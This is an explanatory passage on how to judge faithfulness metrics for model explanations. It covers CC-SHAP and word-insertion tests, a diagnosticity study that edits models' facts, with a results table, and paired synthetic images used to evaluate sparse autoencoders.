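Different faithfulness scores can rank the same models very differently. On a set of commonsense questions, the largest chatbot scored lowest of the six models on CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to compare the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. It scored second highest on the patching score and highest on a test that inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word.

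The word-insertion test has loopholes. A model that copies the whole question into its explanation will always mention the inserted word. A model whose answer never changes also gets a perfect score, although this shows only that its answers are stable.

Sun found a similar lack of agreement after training models to do better on particular tests of their written reasoning. Improvement on one test did not consistently carry over to others, which suggests that the tests measure different things. A reported gain on one faithfulness score may therefore be limited to that score.

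### Testing the tests

Researchers can test a faithfulness score on pairs of explanations where they already know which one is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure called diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which the more faithful explanation gets the higher score. Diagnosticity is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and .50 if it ranks them at random.

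It is hard to know which free-text explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this by changing the facts a model relies on, usually by putting new ones in its prompt. They made one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. Both claims about her job are false, so a rater who knows pop music would have little reason to prefer either explanation.

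They evaluated seven kinds of test on four tasks. Four of the tests alter the reasoning a model writes before answering, by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three changes should affect the answer and paraphrasing should not. The table gives diagnosticity for these four tests and for CC-SHAP applied to the same reasoning, with results for Qwen2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second.

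| Test | Fact checks | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | .752 / .416 | .501 / .300 | .468 / .286 | .490 / .465 |
| Dots | .824 / .280 | .554 / .551 | .432 / .266 | .515 / .470 |
| Mistakes | .493 / .405 | .580 / .599 | .579 / .417 | .440 / .550 |
| Paraphrasing | .561 / .563 | .561 / .509 | .609 / .581 | .510 / .535 |
| CC-SHAP | .559 / .598 | .318 / .939 | .539 / .506 | .490 / .540 |

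No test was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, doing significantly better than chance in five of its eight measurements, though it never scored above .609. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on fact checks but did worse than chance for Gemma on the same task.

Two other tests scored near zero, which makes them look much worse than they are. Simulatability, which checks whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, scored between .005 and .077, and the word-insertion test scored zero. These tests give only a few possible scores, so the two explanations usually tie, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, although random guessing would never produce one. When they scored the dots test by whether the answer changed instead of by its probability, its diagnosticity for Qwen on fact checks fell from .824 to .008. A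 near-zero result therefore means that a test can't distinguish the two explanations in an individual pair, not that it favors unfaithful explanations.

The known answers may not always have been right, either. The researchers checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checks, but less than half the time on analogies. The edit for analogies was meant to make the model forget well-known capitals, and it apparently often failed. CC-SHAP's high score of .939 comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

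The tests did not clearly improve with larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. This is a good reason not to judge crowd ratings against any one of these faithfulness scores as if it were the truth, because when the two disagree, the score may be wrong.

### Pairs that differ in one thing

Researchers can be surer of the answer if they build the inputs themselves. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. In one pair, the same bird has a plain belly in the first image and a striped belly in the second.

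They first matched each attribute to a small group of features that were active on images with that attribute and inactive on others. Then they checked whether those features changed as expected between the two images in each pair. If the belly changes from plain to striped, for example, the features matched to stripes should turn on and those matched to a plain belly should turn off. This can expose a feature that seemed to respond to stripes but actually responded to the leaves behind striped birds, because the leaves are the same in both images, so the feature would stay the same.

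The researchers also ran their measures on untrained autoencoders, whose features should be meaningless. Of their measures, only the matching score and the score on the image pairs reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the attributes better but tended to respond less accurately to the changes between paired images, possibly because with more features, one is more likely to fit by coincidence. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

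This test, like a description of what activates a neuron, covers what a feature responds to but not its effect on the output. It also depends on a list of attributes that people chose to annotate. For film reviews, the list would probably include praise, humor and complaints about the acting. A feature that responds only to Dan's sign-off would match none of these and look uninterpretable, unless someone had already made pairs of reviews with and without the sign-off.
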